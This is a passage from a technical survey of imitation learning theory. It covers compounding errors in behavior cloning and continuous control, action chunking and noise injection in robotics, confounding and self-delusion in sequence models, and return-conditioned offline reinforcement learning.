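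The theorem is correct, but it doesn't solve the problem in the example. Model B has the smaller KL divergence (first row of the table above). To convert a divergence into lost reward, Xu and colleagues use the standard bound √(KL/2), for rewards between 0 and 1. This gives 0.59 for Model A, whose true worst case is 0.001, and 0.54 for Model B, whose true worst case is 0.41. The approximation factor no longer depends on the length of the text, but the smallest divergence does. Both divergences grow in proportion to length, so by about 3,500 tokens both bounds exceed 1, the largest possible loss, and are uninformative.

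Model B is better than Model A in coverage, the subject of *The Coverage Principle* (2025). A model has good coverage if the source rarely produces a text that the model makes at least N times less probable than the source does. For N = 100, this happens with about one text in 12,000 for Model B and one in 1,000 for Model A. Good coverage matters if a later stage will draw many samples and keep the best, since at least one of them must be good. *The Coverage Principle* proves that maximum likelihood can achieve good coverage, with no explicit dependence on length, even when the log loss over whole texts is too large to guarantee anything. This result is less useful for a system that acts on its first sample.

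### Copying an expert who makes slips

Cloning may also imitate the recorded expert accurately and still disappoint, because the expert's behavior is not quite what users want. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert who follows a good policy but, with probability η at each step, draws an action from a noise distribution instead. The learner must match the good policy without reproducing the noise.

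If the learner has only recordings, the number of trajectories required can grow like (1 − η)^(−H), even if the learner knows the noise rate η and the kind of noise. When the expert slips at 1 percent of steps, only about one in 23,000 recordings of 1,000 steps contains no slips. Doubling the length H to 2,000 steps raises the requirement from tens of thousands of times the usual amount of data to hundreds of millions of times. Like the quadratic theorem, this result describes a worst case. If the learner can ask the same noisy expert about states it reaches itself, the requirement grows only polynomially with H.

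Sriraman and colleagues trained small transformers to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate results. When the expert made no errors, log-loss cloning learned faster than the interactive methods they compared it with. They then made the expert err with probability 0.2 at each token and write only random tokens after its first error. Cloning learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the expert. This noise is far more severe than typos in human text, because a writer usually continues sensibly after a typo.

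They also trained a 270-million-parameter language model to imitate a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. Cloning did substantially worse than the interactive methods, even without added noise. Misspecification may explain the difference, since the student was much smaller than its teacher, but the experiment did not isolate that cause.

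## Continuous actions: how an accurate imitator can destabilize a stable system

The horizon-free guarantee for log loss applies only if the learner takes exactly the expert's action at almost every step. A learner can match words or chess moves exactly, but not steering angles. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of a learner that has to predict an unknown function on the interval from 0 to 1, where the slope never exceeds 1. The learner is given the function's exact values at n points. Its typical error elsewhere can fall to about 1/n, or about a thousandth with a thousand points. But in the worst case, the probability that a prediction is exactly right is zero, however large n is.

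The squared Hellinger distance between the learner and the expert can then stay at its maximum, which makes the guarantee from Foster and colleagues too weak to be useful. Rounding the actions avoids this, but Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error can grow exponentially with the length of the run. Whether imitation works for continuous actions therefore depends on how the system responds to small errors.

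### Stable with the expert and without

Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong form of stability. Take two runs of the same system, with states x and x′ and actions u and u′. The system is exponentially stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, for any starting states and any actions,

‖x(t+1) − x′(t+1)‖ ≤ Cρ^t ‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + Σ Cρ^(t−k) ‖u(k) − u′(k)‖

with the sum running over the steps k from 1 to t. With C = 2 and ρ = 0.9, for example, a single action error of size 1 shifts the next state by at most 2, and the state 50 steps later by about 0.01 at most.

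They assume this property both for the system without any feedback (open-loop stability) and for the system with the expert in control (closed-loop stability). The expert is also deterministic and smooth, so its actions change gradually with the state. These conditions are very favorable, because errors die out both when the expert is in control and when there is no control at all. The learner's own feedback can still make errors grow.

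### Two systems with identical recordings

The proof uses two systems that differ only in ways that don't show up in the expert's recordings. The state has two parts, p and q, which the controller can push by u and v respectively. The numbers below are for one choice of the construction's free parameter.

| | Next p | Next q | Expert's u | Expert's v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1.2p + 0.3q + u | −0.3p + 0.6q + v | −1.2p − 0.3q | 0.3p |
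| System 2 | −0.95p + 0.3q + u | 0.6q + v | 0.95p − 0.3q | 0 |

In each system, the expert brings p to zero in one step, and q shrinks by 40 percent per step. If p is zero in every recorded state, the recordings from the two systems are identical. Both show q shrinking while the expert plays u = −0.3q and v = 0, and neither shows how the expert would respond if p were not zero.

A linear learner that copies the expert correctly on these recordings outputs u = ap − 0.3q, where a is a guess. The next p is then (1.2 + a)p in system 1 and (a − 0.95)p in system 2. For errors in p to shrink to zero, a must lie between −2.2 and −0.2 in system 1 and between −0.05 and 1.95 in system 2, so no value of a works for both.

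| Learner's response to p | Multiplier for p in system 1 | Multiplier for p in system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First expert's, a = −1.2 | 0 | −2.15 |
| Second expert's, a = 0.95 | 2.15 | 0 |
| Best compromise, a = −0.125 | 1.075 | −1.075 |

Even with the best compromise, an error in p grows by 7.5 percent per step in both systems, so after 100 steps it is nearly 1,400 times as large.

Both systems are stable without any control. In system 1, an error of 1 in p rises to about 1.6, then falls below 0.001 by step 100. Although p alone would grow by 20 percent a step, a positive p pushes q down, and a negative q pulls p back. The learner copies the expert's −0.3q correctly, but this term cancels that pull and destabilizes the system. The expert can safely cancel the pull because it also corrects p directly, but that correction does not appear in the recordings.

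The proof also needs an initial error in p. The demonstrations contain no noise, so a learner could copy a purely linear expert exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore start half of the runs in a separate region, where the right first action depends on a curved function that the learner isn't given. The expert uses this function, so its first action takes the system exactly to p = q = 0, where it stays. The learner has to estimate the function from examples, which leaves a small error in p. The rest of the proof extends the argument to nonlinear policies, using the fact that any smooth policy is nearly linear close to zero.

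This argument depends on the learner not knowing which system it is in. If it knew, it could limit its search to policies that keep that system stable, though the search might take a lot of computation.

### The exponential lower bound

In the full theorem, the unknown function has k input variables, and s ≥ 2 measures how smooth it is. With n demonstrations, some learning method achieves

on-expert error ≤ C₁ · n^(−s/k)

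where the error is summed over the steps of a run. But for every method that returns what the theorem calls simple policies, there is a system in the family on which

execution error ≥ C₂ · min(1.05^H · n^(−s/k), 1/(ML²))

Here H is the horizon, L bounds how steeply the learner's average action changes with the state, and M bounds how sharply it curves. The constants C₁ and C₂ depend only on s and k.

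The factor 1.05^H doubles about every 14 steps, reaching about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. More data offsets this growth very slowly. If s = 2 and k = 4, the on-expert error falls as 1/√n, so keeping the lower bound at the same level over 100 more steps takes about 17,000 times as many demonstrations.

A policy counts as simple if it is smooth, uses only the current state, and is either deterministic or adds random noise with the same distribution in every state. Such noise doesn't help, because two runs with the same noise drift apart exactly as they would without it. The theorem places conditions only on the trained policy, so it covers both behavior cloning and offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data with rewards attached. It holds even if the learning algorithm is given the rule for scoring runs. A second theorem shows that errors of this size occur with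 at least a constant probability, so the failures are not confined to rare runs.

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that policies outside this class are no more accurate on the expert's states. So an engineer who compares policies by their error on held-out recordings would have no reason to pick one that avoids the problem.

### When doing nothing does better

Simchowitz and colleagues turned their construction into a benchmark and trained several imitators on it. They scored each imitator by its largest drift so far in the one direction that the expert keeps at zero. An ordinary neural network trained with squared error drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which generates an action by starting from random numbers and removing noise in several rounds, so that its randomness can depend on the state, drifted less. It drifted even less when it executed four or eight actions at a time without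 observing the state in between.

Two baselines that ignored the state, zero control and random control, ended with better scores than every learned policy. Their errors were larger at first but did not accumulate, because the system is stable when left alone. The result shows how much of the learned policies' drift came from their own feedback. It doesn't show that random control imitates the expert, because the score measures only drift.

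During one training run with a horizon of 32, the ordinary network's drift increased while its validation loss (its error on held-out recordings) fell.

A related problem appears during the training of ordinary cloned policies. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts a network after each small random batch of examples, so the weights keep fluctuating even late in training. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, found that these fluctuations hardly changed the prediction loss but made the reward over long runs swing sharply from one update to the next. They traced the swings to unstable feedback between the policy and the system, which amplifies small changes in the weights. In the scalar van example, a steering gain of 0.19 gives a multiplier of 1.01, which makes a displacement about 21,000 times as large over 1,000 steps. Raising the gain to 0.21 lowers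 the multiplier to 0.99, and the displacement shrinks almost to zero over the same number of steps.

Many standard remedies did not remove the swings, but acting with an exponential moving average of the policy's weights, in which recent updates count most, worked surprisingly well. An engineer who cannot use averaging should at least test several saved versions of a policy in closed loop, because the validation loss won't show which of them were saved when performance had dropped.

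### Ways around the theorem

A policy can escape the lower bound by giving up any one of the three properties that make it simple. Simchowitz and colleagues show how with a system in which the next state is either 1.2x + u or −1.2x + u, and the learner doesn't know which. (They allow any number above 1 in place of 1.2.) Any rule u = kx makes errors grow by at least 20 percent a step in one of the two cases. Four other strategies work:

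- **Alternating.** The policy plays −1.2x at one step and 1.2x at the next. One of the two is right and brings the state to zero. The other multiplies it by 2.4 in size, but only once.
- **Remembering.** After one step, the policy can work out the sign from what its last action did, and then cancel the error exactly.
- **Tossing a coin.** The policy plays 1.2x or −1.2x at random in each step. A correct choice ends the error for good, and a wrong one multiplies it by 2.4. If the error starts at one in a million and any error above 1 counts as 1, the expected error never exceeds about 20 in a million.
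- **Switching by size.** The policy picks the sign according to the size of x, in bands that get narrower and narrower toward zero. This is deterministic but very far from smooth, and the error never grows by more than a factor of about 6.

The coin toss works only because the random part scales with the state. Even so, the expected error shrinks more slowly than the initial error does. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, in their main construction, a broad class of random policies with smooth averages cannot avoid this slowdown. Over long runs, the execution error of these policies falls more slowly with additional data than the on-expert error.

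Better data can also solve this problem. In the two-system example, a few recordings with p slightly away from zero would show how the expert responds to p and so determine a. Simchowitz and colleagues prove more generally that if the expert's states at each step after the first are spread out smoothly in all directions, the policies are smooth and the on-expert error is small, then ordinary behavior cloning has an execution error that grows only in proportion to H. This holds even if the system is unstable without control, as long as the expert stabilizes it. However, skilled experts tend not to produce such varied data.

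If the system itself is unstable, the lower bound applies to every policy, including random ones and ones with memory. It becomes 2^H times the achievable on-expert error, up to a constant, and the factor 2^H passes a million after 20 steps. The bound holds even if the expert eliminates any deviation within a single step. The proof needs a state with many dimensions, at least 43 for a run of 100 steps. In one dimension, a learner can find the unknown sign by trying an action, but with many dimensions there are presumably too many possibilities to try before the error becomes large.

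### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

Zhang and colleagues analyze two remedies that roboticists already use, one for each kind of system. The first is action chunking, in which the policy predicts the next several actions from the current state and executes them without observing the state again. Within a chunk there is no feedback, so an open-loop stable system shrinks any existing error by itself. The policy responds to its own errors only at the start of each chunk. If the chunk is long enough, the system removes more error than the policy adds.

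Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, states the required number of steps as

k ≥ log(A) / log(1/ρ)

where A is a polynomial in the steepness L and the stability constant C. If A were 10, a system that shrinks errors by 10 percent a step would need chunks of 22 steps, and one that shrinks them by 5 percent would need 45. As ρ approaches 1, the required length grows without limit.

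Chunked policies can be smooth, but their actions depend on more than the current state, so the first lower bound doesn't apply to them. Zhang and colleagues argue that open-loop stability is realistic for many robot arms. The policy often outputs only a target position, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there and corrects disturbances on the way. The system the policy controls, the arm together with its low-level controller, is then already stable. For a system that is unstable without feedback, like the van in the scalar example, chunking is the wrong remedy, because the error grows during each chunk while the policy isn't using new observations.

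The second remedy, noise injection, is for those systems. Random noise disturbs some of the expert's actions as they are carried out, and the recordings show how the expert responds to the resulting states. In the two-system example, noise would move p away from zero, and the expert's next action would show whether to correct it with −1.2p or 0.95p. The shifted camera images in ALVINN's training served a similar purpose.

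Zhang and colleagues prove that noise of a fixed size, equal in all action directions, is enough to prevent errors from growing exponentially. Because the noise enters through the actions, as the learner's own errors do, it reaches the states to which those errors could lead, even if it doesn't move the system in every possible direction. The expert therefore doesn't have to correct the learner over several rounds, as in DAgger. In their simulations of a running two-legged robot (HalfCheetah), sufficiently large noise performed about as well as the more complicated iterative methods. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than DAgger, which can perform badly when the learner's early attempts are so poor that the expert labels unhelpful states.

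### How often robot policies correct their errors

Goyal tested the stability assumption on twelve simulated manipulation tasks, such as lifting a block, hanging a tool and opening a drawer. He disturbed a single action by about the size of a trained policy's typical error, then tracked the gap between the disturbed run and an undisturbed one. In the open-loop test, the robot replayed the remaining actions unchanged. In the closed-loop test, which covered the ten tasks that had a trained policy, the policy chose a new action at every step. Goyal called a state stable if the gap shrank at a rate that would at least halve it over the 24-step measurement, and unstable if it grew at a rate that would at least double it. He classed all other states as unresolved, including those where the measurement was too uncertain.

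In closed loop, he found only 3 to 88 stable states per task, compared with hundreds that were not stable. Open-loop replay from the demonstrators' states did little better:

| Open-loop result, demonstrators' states | Share of states, lowest to highest task |
|---|---|
| Stable | 0 to 5.5% |
| Unstable | 3 to 31% |
| Unresolved | 67 to 96% |

These numbers don't support the assumption that errors shrink at a fixed rate everywhere, but they don't show runaway growth either. Most of the unresolved states had growth or decay too slow to count. The gap usually widened in the first few steps and then leveled off. When Goyal measured only 8 steps instead of 24, the unstable share for the lifting task rose from 21 to 70 percent. Choosing new actions at every step often stopped the clear growth seen in open loop, but it almost never made a growing gap shrink.

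The test is also stricter than most tasks require. A robot that grasps a block by a slightly different path has succeeded, even if its run never rejoins the undisturbed one. And if the actions are relative movements ("two centimeters left"), a single wrong one displaces the arm, and replaying the rest does not correct it. Goyal did not measure whether stable states led to more success, so his results are good evidence that cloned policies do not automatically learn to return to their original path, but weaker evidence that this is why they fail. He suggests training on disturbed states and the expert's recoveries from them, which noise injection provides, but he did not test this.

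### Why long chunks help

Even if chunking can prevent errors from compounding, it may help in practice for a different reason. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) propose in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that it makes up for a policy's short memory. People rely on memory when they demonstrate a task, while most robot policies see only the last one or two camera frames. Suppose a person pauses for ten steps before inserting a part. A policy with two frames of context cannot tell how long it has paused, so it may keep pausing until time runs out. If it commits to a long enough chunk, it can copy the whole pause and the insertion that follows.

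To test this, they trained diffusion policies that predicted 15 actions at a time, and varied how many of these the robot executed before taking a new observation. On all four simulated tasks, policies trained on human demonstrations did best when the robot executed an intermediate number, while those trained on a memoryless expert did best with a new observation after every action. On a furniture-assembly task, they then gave the scripted expert human-like habits, such as pauses and repeated attempts at alignment, and executing more actions between observations became better again.

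They also tried to reduce compounding errors directly on the furniture task. With only 100 demonstrations from the memoryless expert, executing four actions at a time worked best, which fits the account from Zhang and colleagues. Increasing the demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 changed the best number of actions only slightly. Three rounds of expert corrections, with 40 new demonstrations each, also had little effect on that number. The corrections improved basic skills such as inserting and screwing, but a policy trained on the expert with human-like habits still got stuck repeating alignment movements.

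If missing memory is the problem, showing the policy more frames should help. Zeng and colleagues tested this with a real two-armed robot on two tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a small bag, with 20 trials per setting.

| Frames the policy sees | Actions between looks | Success with the pill | Success with the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
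| 2 | 8 | 75% | 80% |
| 8 | 2 | 90% | 85% |
| 8 | 8 | 60% | 55% |

The best policies received more frames and took new observations often. With 20 trials, the difference between 75 and 90 percent could easily be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in the simulations. At 12 frames, though, the best results fell to 75 percent on both tasks.

Zhang and colleagues found that long chunks helped on a simulated tool-hanging task even with a memoryless expert that saw the full state. Zeng and colleagues suspect that too little training data made compounding errors unusually important there. They also note that this expert succeeded only about 70 percent of the time, so keeping only its successful runs could make the remaining data look as if the expert had a memory. They did not test either explanation on that task.

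The two accounts are compatible. Chunking prevents exponential error growth under the conditions of the theorem, and this effect may matter most when data is scarce. But with a few hundred human demonstrations, at least on these tasks, chunking seems to succeed more because it makes up for the policy's missing memory. A team that uses long chunks for that reason gives up quick reactions and could probably do better with a policy that sees more of the past.

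### Robust on recordings, fragile in use

Noise in the robot's sensor readings during training has a very different effect from noise in the expert's actions. In *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, Malili (2026) trained policies on two simulated tasks, picking up a can and fitting a nut onto a peg, with 200 human demonstrations each. He added random errors to the object's recorded position but left the expert's actions unchanged.

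The policies learned to discount the noisy reading. They could do so because a person steers the robot's hand toward the object, so the position of the hand also indicates where the object is. Malili writes the remaining response to the reading, as a share of the response without noise, as

α = V / (V + s²)

where s² is the variance of the noise and V is the variance of the error the policy makes when it infers the object's position without the reading. For diffusion policies on the can task, α was 0.25 with noise of 12 millimeters and 0.087 with 24. A reading that is off by 10 millimeters should then shift the second policy's aim by less than 1 millimeter. In an open-loop test on recorded states, this policy looks very robust.

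That protection did not carry over to closed-loop runs, where the policy moves the hand. If a constant error in the reading draws the hand to the wrong place, the hand's position then seems to confirm the error. In all 15 policies that met the conditions for the test, a constant error of 10 millimeters shifted the aim by more than α predicted, and in 8 of them the aim shifted by almost the full 10 millimeters.

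The diffusion policies that responded least to the reading in open loop also succeeded least often in closed loop, even when Malili gave them perfect readings:

| Noise in training, can task | Closed-loop success with perfect readings |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 6 mm | 88% |
| 12 mm | 65% |
| 24 mm | 22% |

Malili noticed this relationship only after seeing the data, so he tested it on diffusion policies trained with two new noise levels, 9 and 18 millimeters. Before running the policies, he predicted success rates of 76 and 40 percent from the measured α alone. The actual rates were 76 and 38 percent. The relationship was weak for a simpler type of network, and each setting had only two training runs. The amount of noise in training predicted success as well as α did, so the low response to the reading may not be what causes the failures.

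## Observing an action and choosing one: conditioning and intervention

A robot's hand position is good evidence of where an object is only while someone who can see the object guides the hand. Any action can stop being good evidence in this way if the expert had reasons for it that the learner cannot see. This happens even if the model predicts the recordings perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a game about two boxes to explain the problem.

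### A prize or a frog

One of two boxes contains a prize, worth +1, and the other contains a frog, worth −1. The prize is equally likely to be in either. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, a the box that someone opens, and o what they find. The expert knows θ and always opens the box with the prize. The recordings show a and o but not θ.

Before the expert chooses, a model trained on these recordings gives each box the same probability:

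P(a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) · P(θ = 1) + P(a = 1 | θ = 2) · P(θ = 2) = 1 · ½ + 0 · ½ = ½

If the expert chooses box 1, Bayes' rule shows where the prize must be:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 · ½) / (1 · ½ + 0 · ½) = 1

The probability of finding the prize, P(o = +1 | a = 1), is then also 1. These numbers are all correct as predictions about the expert.

When the model chooses in the expert's place, it has no information about θ, so it picks a box at random. If it then conditions on this pick as it would on the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in whichever box it picked, but half the time that box contains the frog. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

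The error arises because θ is a confounder, a hidden cause of both the expert's action and its outcome. To intervene on the action, written do(a), is to set it from outside. The expert's rule P(a | θ) gives way to a choice that does not depend on θ, and everything else in the game stays the same. The pick then carries no information about the prize:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = ½

P(o = +1 | do(a = 1)) = P(o = +1 | θ = 1, a = 1) · ½ + P(o = +1 | θ = 2, a = 1) · ½ = 1 · ½ + 0 · ½ = ½

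Intervention does not help the model find the prize, since nobody without access to θ can win more than half the time. But the false certainty can lead to worse decisions. Suppose the player can also walk away with a guaranteed 0.5. Opening a box is worth 0 on average, so walking away is better. A planner that used the conditional probabilities would value either box at +1 and turn down the guaranteed 0.5.

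Working out the effect of an intervention requires knowing what causes what. Suppose a host waits for the player to touch a box and then puts the prize in it. The recordings would be identical, but P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) would now be 1, because the choice determines where the prize goes.

### The term that intervention deletes

After the box is open, the two ways of treating the action give these probabilities for θ, up to a constant:

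P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Conditioning and intervention differ only in the term P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would choose a. Intervention drops this term but keeps P(o | θ, a), because the result of an action is evidence about θ no matter who chose the action.

If the model opens box 1 and finds the frog, the second formula correctly puts the prize in box 2. The first formula gives ½ · 1 · 0 for box 1 and ½ · 0 · 1 for box 2. Both are zero because no recording shows an expert finding a frog, so the formula gives no answer.

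*A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) had made the same argument with the example of a statistician who fits a model to some data and uses it to simulate a second data set. She would never treat the simulated data as evidence for her model. If she gives the simulation to the source of the original data, and the source produces a new data set in response, she should learn from the new data, taking into account what she gave the source. The correct formula therefore includes the probability of the new data given the simulation, but not the probability of the simulation itself.

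Control engineers rarely run into this problem because they usually treat an action as an input that selects a probability distribution, not as a random event with its own probability. It arises when one model predicts both actions and observations, as a transformer trained on whole recordings does.

### Many steps

Over many steps, the same rule applies to each part of the history. The model conditions on past observations and intervenes on its own past actions, so it draws its next action from

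P(a(t+1) | do(a(1), …, a(t)), o(1), …, o(t))

If θ stays the same throughout, this equals

Σ P(a(t+1) | θ, history) · P(θ | do(a(1), …, a(t)), o(1), …, o(t))

with the sum running over the possible values of θ. The first factor is what the expert would do if θ had that value. The second is how probable that value is, given only the results of past actions. A simple way to draw from such a weighted sum is to pick one value of θ at random according to the second factor, and then act as the expert would if it were true. This is Thompson sampling, an established method for agents that have to learn about a problem while acting in it. Ortega and colleagues arrive at it from the rules for interventions alone.

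They illustrate the difference with five slot machines, or "arms." The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best, but pulls it only 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. An imitator that doesn't know the best arm starts by pulling one at random. Its probability that this arm is the best then changes as follows:

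| | Conditioning on the pull | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 20% | 20% |
| After the pull, before the result | 60% | 20% |
| After a pull that pays nothing | 33% | 8% |
| After a pull that pays out | 82% | 43% |

Conditioning on a pull raises the probability that the arm is the best one, even if the pull pays nothing. An expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best, so the pull multiplies the odds that it is the best by 6. The missing payout divides those odds by only 3, so they end up twice as high.

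More experience does not necessarily correct the mistake. Suppose the imitator is almost certain that a wrong arm is best and pulls it 60 percent of the time, as the expert would if this were true. If the imitator conditions on its own actions, the odds it gives that arm over the truly best one still grow by a factor of about 1.7 in a typical round, whereas if it treats those actions as interventions, the odds shrink by about a third.

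Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 rounds. In one conditioning run, the agent settled on the best arm. In another, it pulled a wrong arm in each of the last 18 rounds, and in the third it mostly pulled a different wrong arm. In all three intervention runs, the agent tried more arms early on and mostly pulled the best one by the end. Six runs are weak evidence on their own, but the results are consistent with the arithmetic.

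*A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008) shows that an agent of this kind converges to the right expert's behavior under two conditions. The first, boundedness, is related to ergodicity, which roughly means that early events do not determine long-run behavior. The second is that any two hypotheses the agent cannot tell apart prescribe the same policy. Convergence may still be slow because the agent does not choose actions to gain information.

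### When the two agree

Conditioning and intervention give the same answer if the learner sees θ, because the action then adds nothing to what the learner knows about θ. They also agree if no hidden variable affects both the expert's actions and their results. They nearly agree if the observations soon reveal θ. For example, if the best arm paid out 99 percent of the time and the others 1 percent, a pull without a payout would divide the odds that the pulled arm is best by 99, so the factor of 6 from conditioning on the pull would hardly matter.

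*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) describes cases where the difference is large. In one, the expert always acts the same way for a given θ, but results are noisy. In another, θ affects the expert everywhere but affects results only in some places. For example, drivers who have heard the weather forecast slow down on icy days. A car that imitates them without the forecast may happen to be driving fast, and its own speed would then count as evidence that there is no ice. This could mislead the car for miles, until it reached a slippery stretch.

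Foster and colleagues' guarantee for log loss does not cover this failure, because it assumes that the world's responses follow the same probabilities for every policy. In the box game, P(o | a) is 1 for the expert and ½ for the imitator. Including θ in the state makes these probabilities equal, but the expert's policy then depends on something the learner cannot see, so the learner's policy class does not contain the expert's policy.

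### Factual and counterfactual training

With suitable training data, a model can learn to treat its past actions as interventions without doing any causal calculations. Ortega and colleagues describe a procedure in which each training run starts with a new value of θ that is shown to the expert but not to the model.

For observations, training works as usual. The model predicts the next observation, the world produces one, and training minimizes the log loss of the prediction. Ortega and colleagues call this factual teaching.

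For actions, the model predicts what the expert would do and then draws its own action from that prediction. The expert, who has watched the whole run, then reveals what it would have done, and the log loss scores the model's prediction against that answer. But the model's own action takes effect and enters the history. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching, because the loss depends on an action that nobody carried out.

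This works because the model chose its actions without knowing θ. Suppose that in many training runs of the box game, the model touches box 1 and the expert then names the box it would open. The expert names box 1 in half of these runs and box 2 in the other half, so the model learns a probability of ½. In recordings of the expert, by contrast, the expert touches box 1 only when the prize is there. Ortega and colleagues prove that, in general, minimizing these losses with a flexible enough model gives exactly the probabilities in which past actions are treated as interventions and past observations as conditions.

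DAgger also asks the expert for answers during the learner's own runs, but its advantage over cloning shrinks as the learner's predictions become exact. When θ is hidden, the expert's answers remain necessary no matter how much data one has or how flexible the model is.

The procedure is harder to apply to conversation, where a user and a model both produce text and nobody knows in advance who will write which word. Ortega and colleagues point out that a model would have to learn each symbol in two versions, one observed and one chosen. A sequence of three binary symbols would then have 64 possible histories instead of 8.

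Recordings alone do not allow counterfactual teaching. If the model's choice differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording doesn't show what would have followed the model's choice. Switching to another recording that starts with the model's choice doesn't help, because θ may have been different in that recording.

Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings can still be enough under strong assumptions. θ must stay fixed within each recording, and the expert must try every action in every state infinitely often. In the slot-machine example, a very long recording of the noisy expert shows both how often each arm pays and how often the expert pulls it. The learner can compare its own results with the payout rates in each recording, without treating its own choice of arms as evidence about θ, and then imitate the experts whose recordings match best. This would fail if the expert only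 ever pulled the best arm, because no recording would show what an arm pays when it isn't the best. For practical use, they let the imitator gather its own data by exploring, and they train a second model on that data to infer θ from results.

### Conditioning on a desired outcome

Some methods deliberately condition on something that hasn't happened yet. In offline reinforcement learning, the recorded runs and rewards often come from people or programs of mixed skill. The Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, learns from these runs to predict the next action given the history and the return-to-go, the total reward still to come in that run. An operator then sets a high target return, and the model produces the actions that usually went with such a return in the data.

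Suppose the data comes from a player who chooses equally often between a sure +1 and a gamble. The gamble pays +10 with probability 0.05 and −10 otherwise, so its mean is 0.05 · 10 − 0.95 · 10 = −9. With a target of +10, the model's probability of gambling is

P(gamble | +10) = (½ · 0.05) / (½ · 0.05 + ½ · 0) = 1

The sure option never gives +10, so every run that ended with +10 contains the gamble. The probability of the gamble given +10 would still be 1 if the player had gambled only once in a million runs. The model has correctly learned what people did when they won 10, but choosing an action requires knowing the average result of taking each action instead.

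Ortega and colleagues regard this as another form of delusion. Someone sets the target from outside, but the model treats it as evidence about hidden circumstances. Here, it treats the target of +10 as evidence that the gamble will succeed.

In this example, entering a target of +1 solves the problem. A target of "at least +1" would not quite work, because the model would gamble in about 5 percent of runs and its average result would be about 0.5.

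Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the general formula. Let β(a | s) be the probability that the people or programs in the data chose action a in state s, and let g be the target return. With unlimited data, the learned policy is

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

The policy starts from how often each action appears in the data and gives more weight to actions that often led to exactly g. The formula does not include an action's average result.

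Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) prove in *You Can't Count on Luck* that a policy of this kind reaches its goal every time if and only if knowing that a run will reach the goal would not help predict what the world does next. A return of +10 fails this test, because knowing that a gambler ends with +10 raises the probability of winning the gamble from 0.05 to 1. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a policy that remembers the whole run. An earlier draft omitted the memory requirement, and Paster and colleagues added it after other researchers found a counterexample.

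The proposed remedy, ESPER, changes what the target means. A neural network first groups the recorded runs so that knowing a run's group does not help predict the world's random events. Each run is then labeled with its group's average return, and the Decision Transformer trains on these labels. In the example, the sure choices would form one group, with an average of +1, and the gambles would form the other, with an average of −9, so even the lucky gambles would be labeled −9.

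They compared ESPER with an ordinary Decision Transformer and with CQL, a method that estimates the value of each action. One test was a gambling game in which a safe action always paid 1. Another was Connect Four against a strong opponent that had a 20 percent chance of failing to block the rightmost column. The third was a short version of the tile puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random. The table shows the best average result with any target, where 1 is the most a policy could achieve:

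| Task | Decision Transformer | ESPER | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

In another test, 20 times as much data did not improve the ordinary method. Half of the games in the Connect Four data came from a player who only stacked tiles in the rightmost column and relied on the opponent to make a mistake. Conditioning on a win mixes this player's lucky victories with sound play. However, these tasks were built to expose the problem. On standard simulated walking and running tasks, where chance matters little, ESPER and the Decision Transformer performed about equally well.

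### When a target return is safe to use

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on three conditions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and H is the horizon. First, at least a share α of the runs in the data must achieve the target return. Second, the world must be nearly deterministic, so that each action has one usual result and the probability of any other is at most ε. Third, the target must go down by the reward received at each step. The average return then falls short of the target by at most

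ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

In a fully deterministic world, ε is 0 and the policy achieves whatever target the data contains, including the best possible return.

The gamble shows how quickly this guarantee weakens. On a scale where −10 is 0 and +10 is 1, with ε = 0.05 and a single step, a target of +10 gives α = 0.025 and a bound of 2.1. That bound exceeds the whole scale, so it guarantees nothing. A target of +1 gives α = 0.5 and a bound of 0.2.

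Sometimes no choice of target is good enough. Suppose a good action succeeds 95 percent of the time and a bad one 5 percent, but the people in the data chose the bad one 95 percent of the time. The return is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Among the successes, good and bad choices are equally common, because 0.05 · 0.95 equals 0.95 · 0.05. A policy with a target of 1 therefore chooses each action half the time and succeeds in half of its runs. That is much better than the 9.5 percent success rate of the people in the data, but far below the 95 percent it would get by always choosing the good action.

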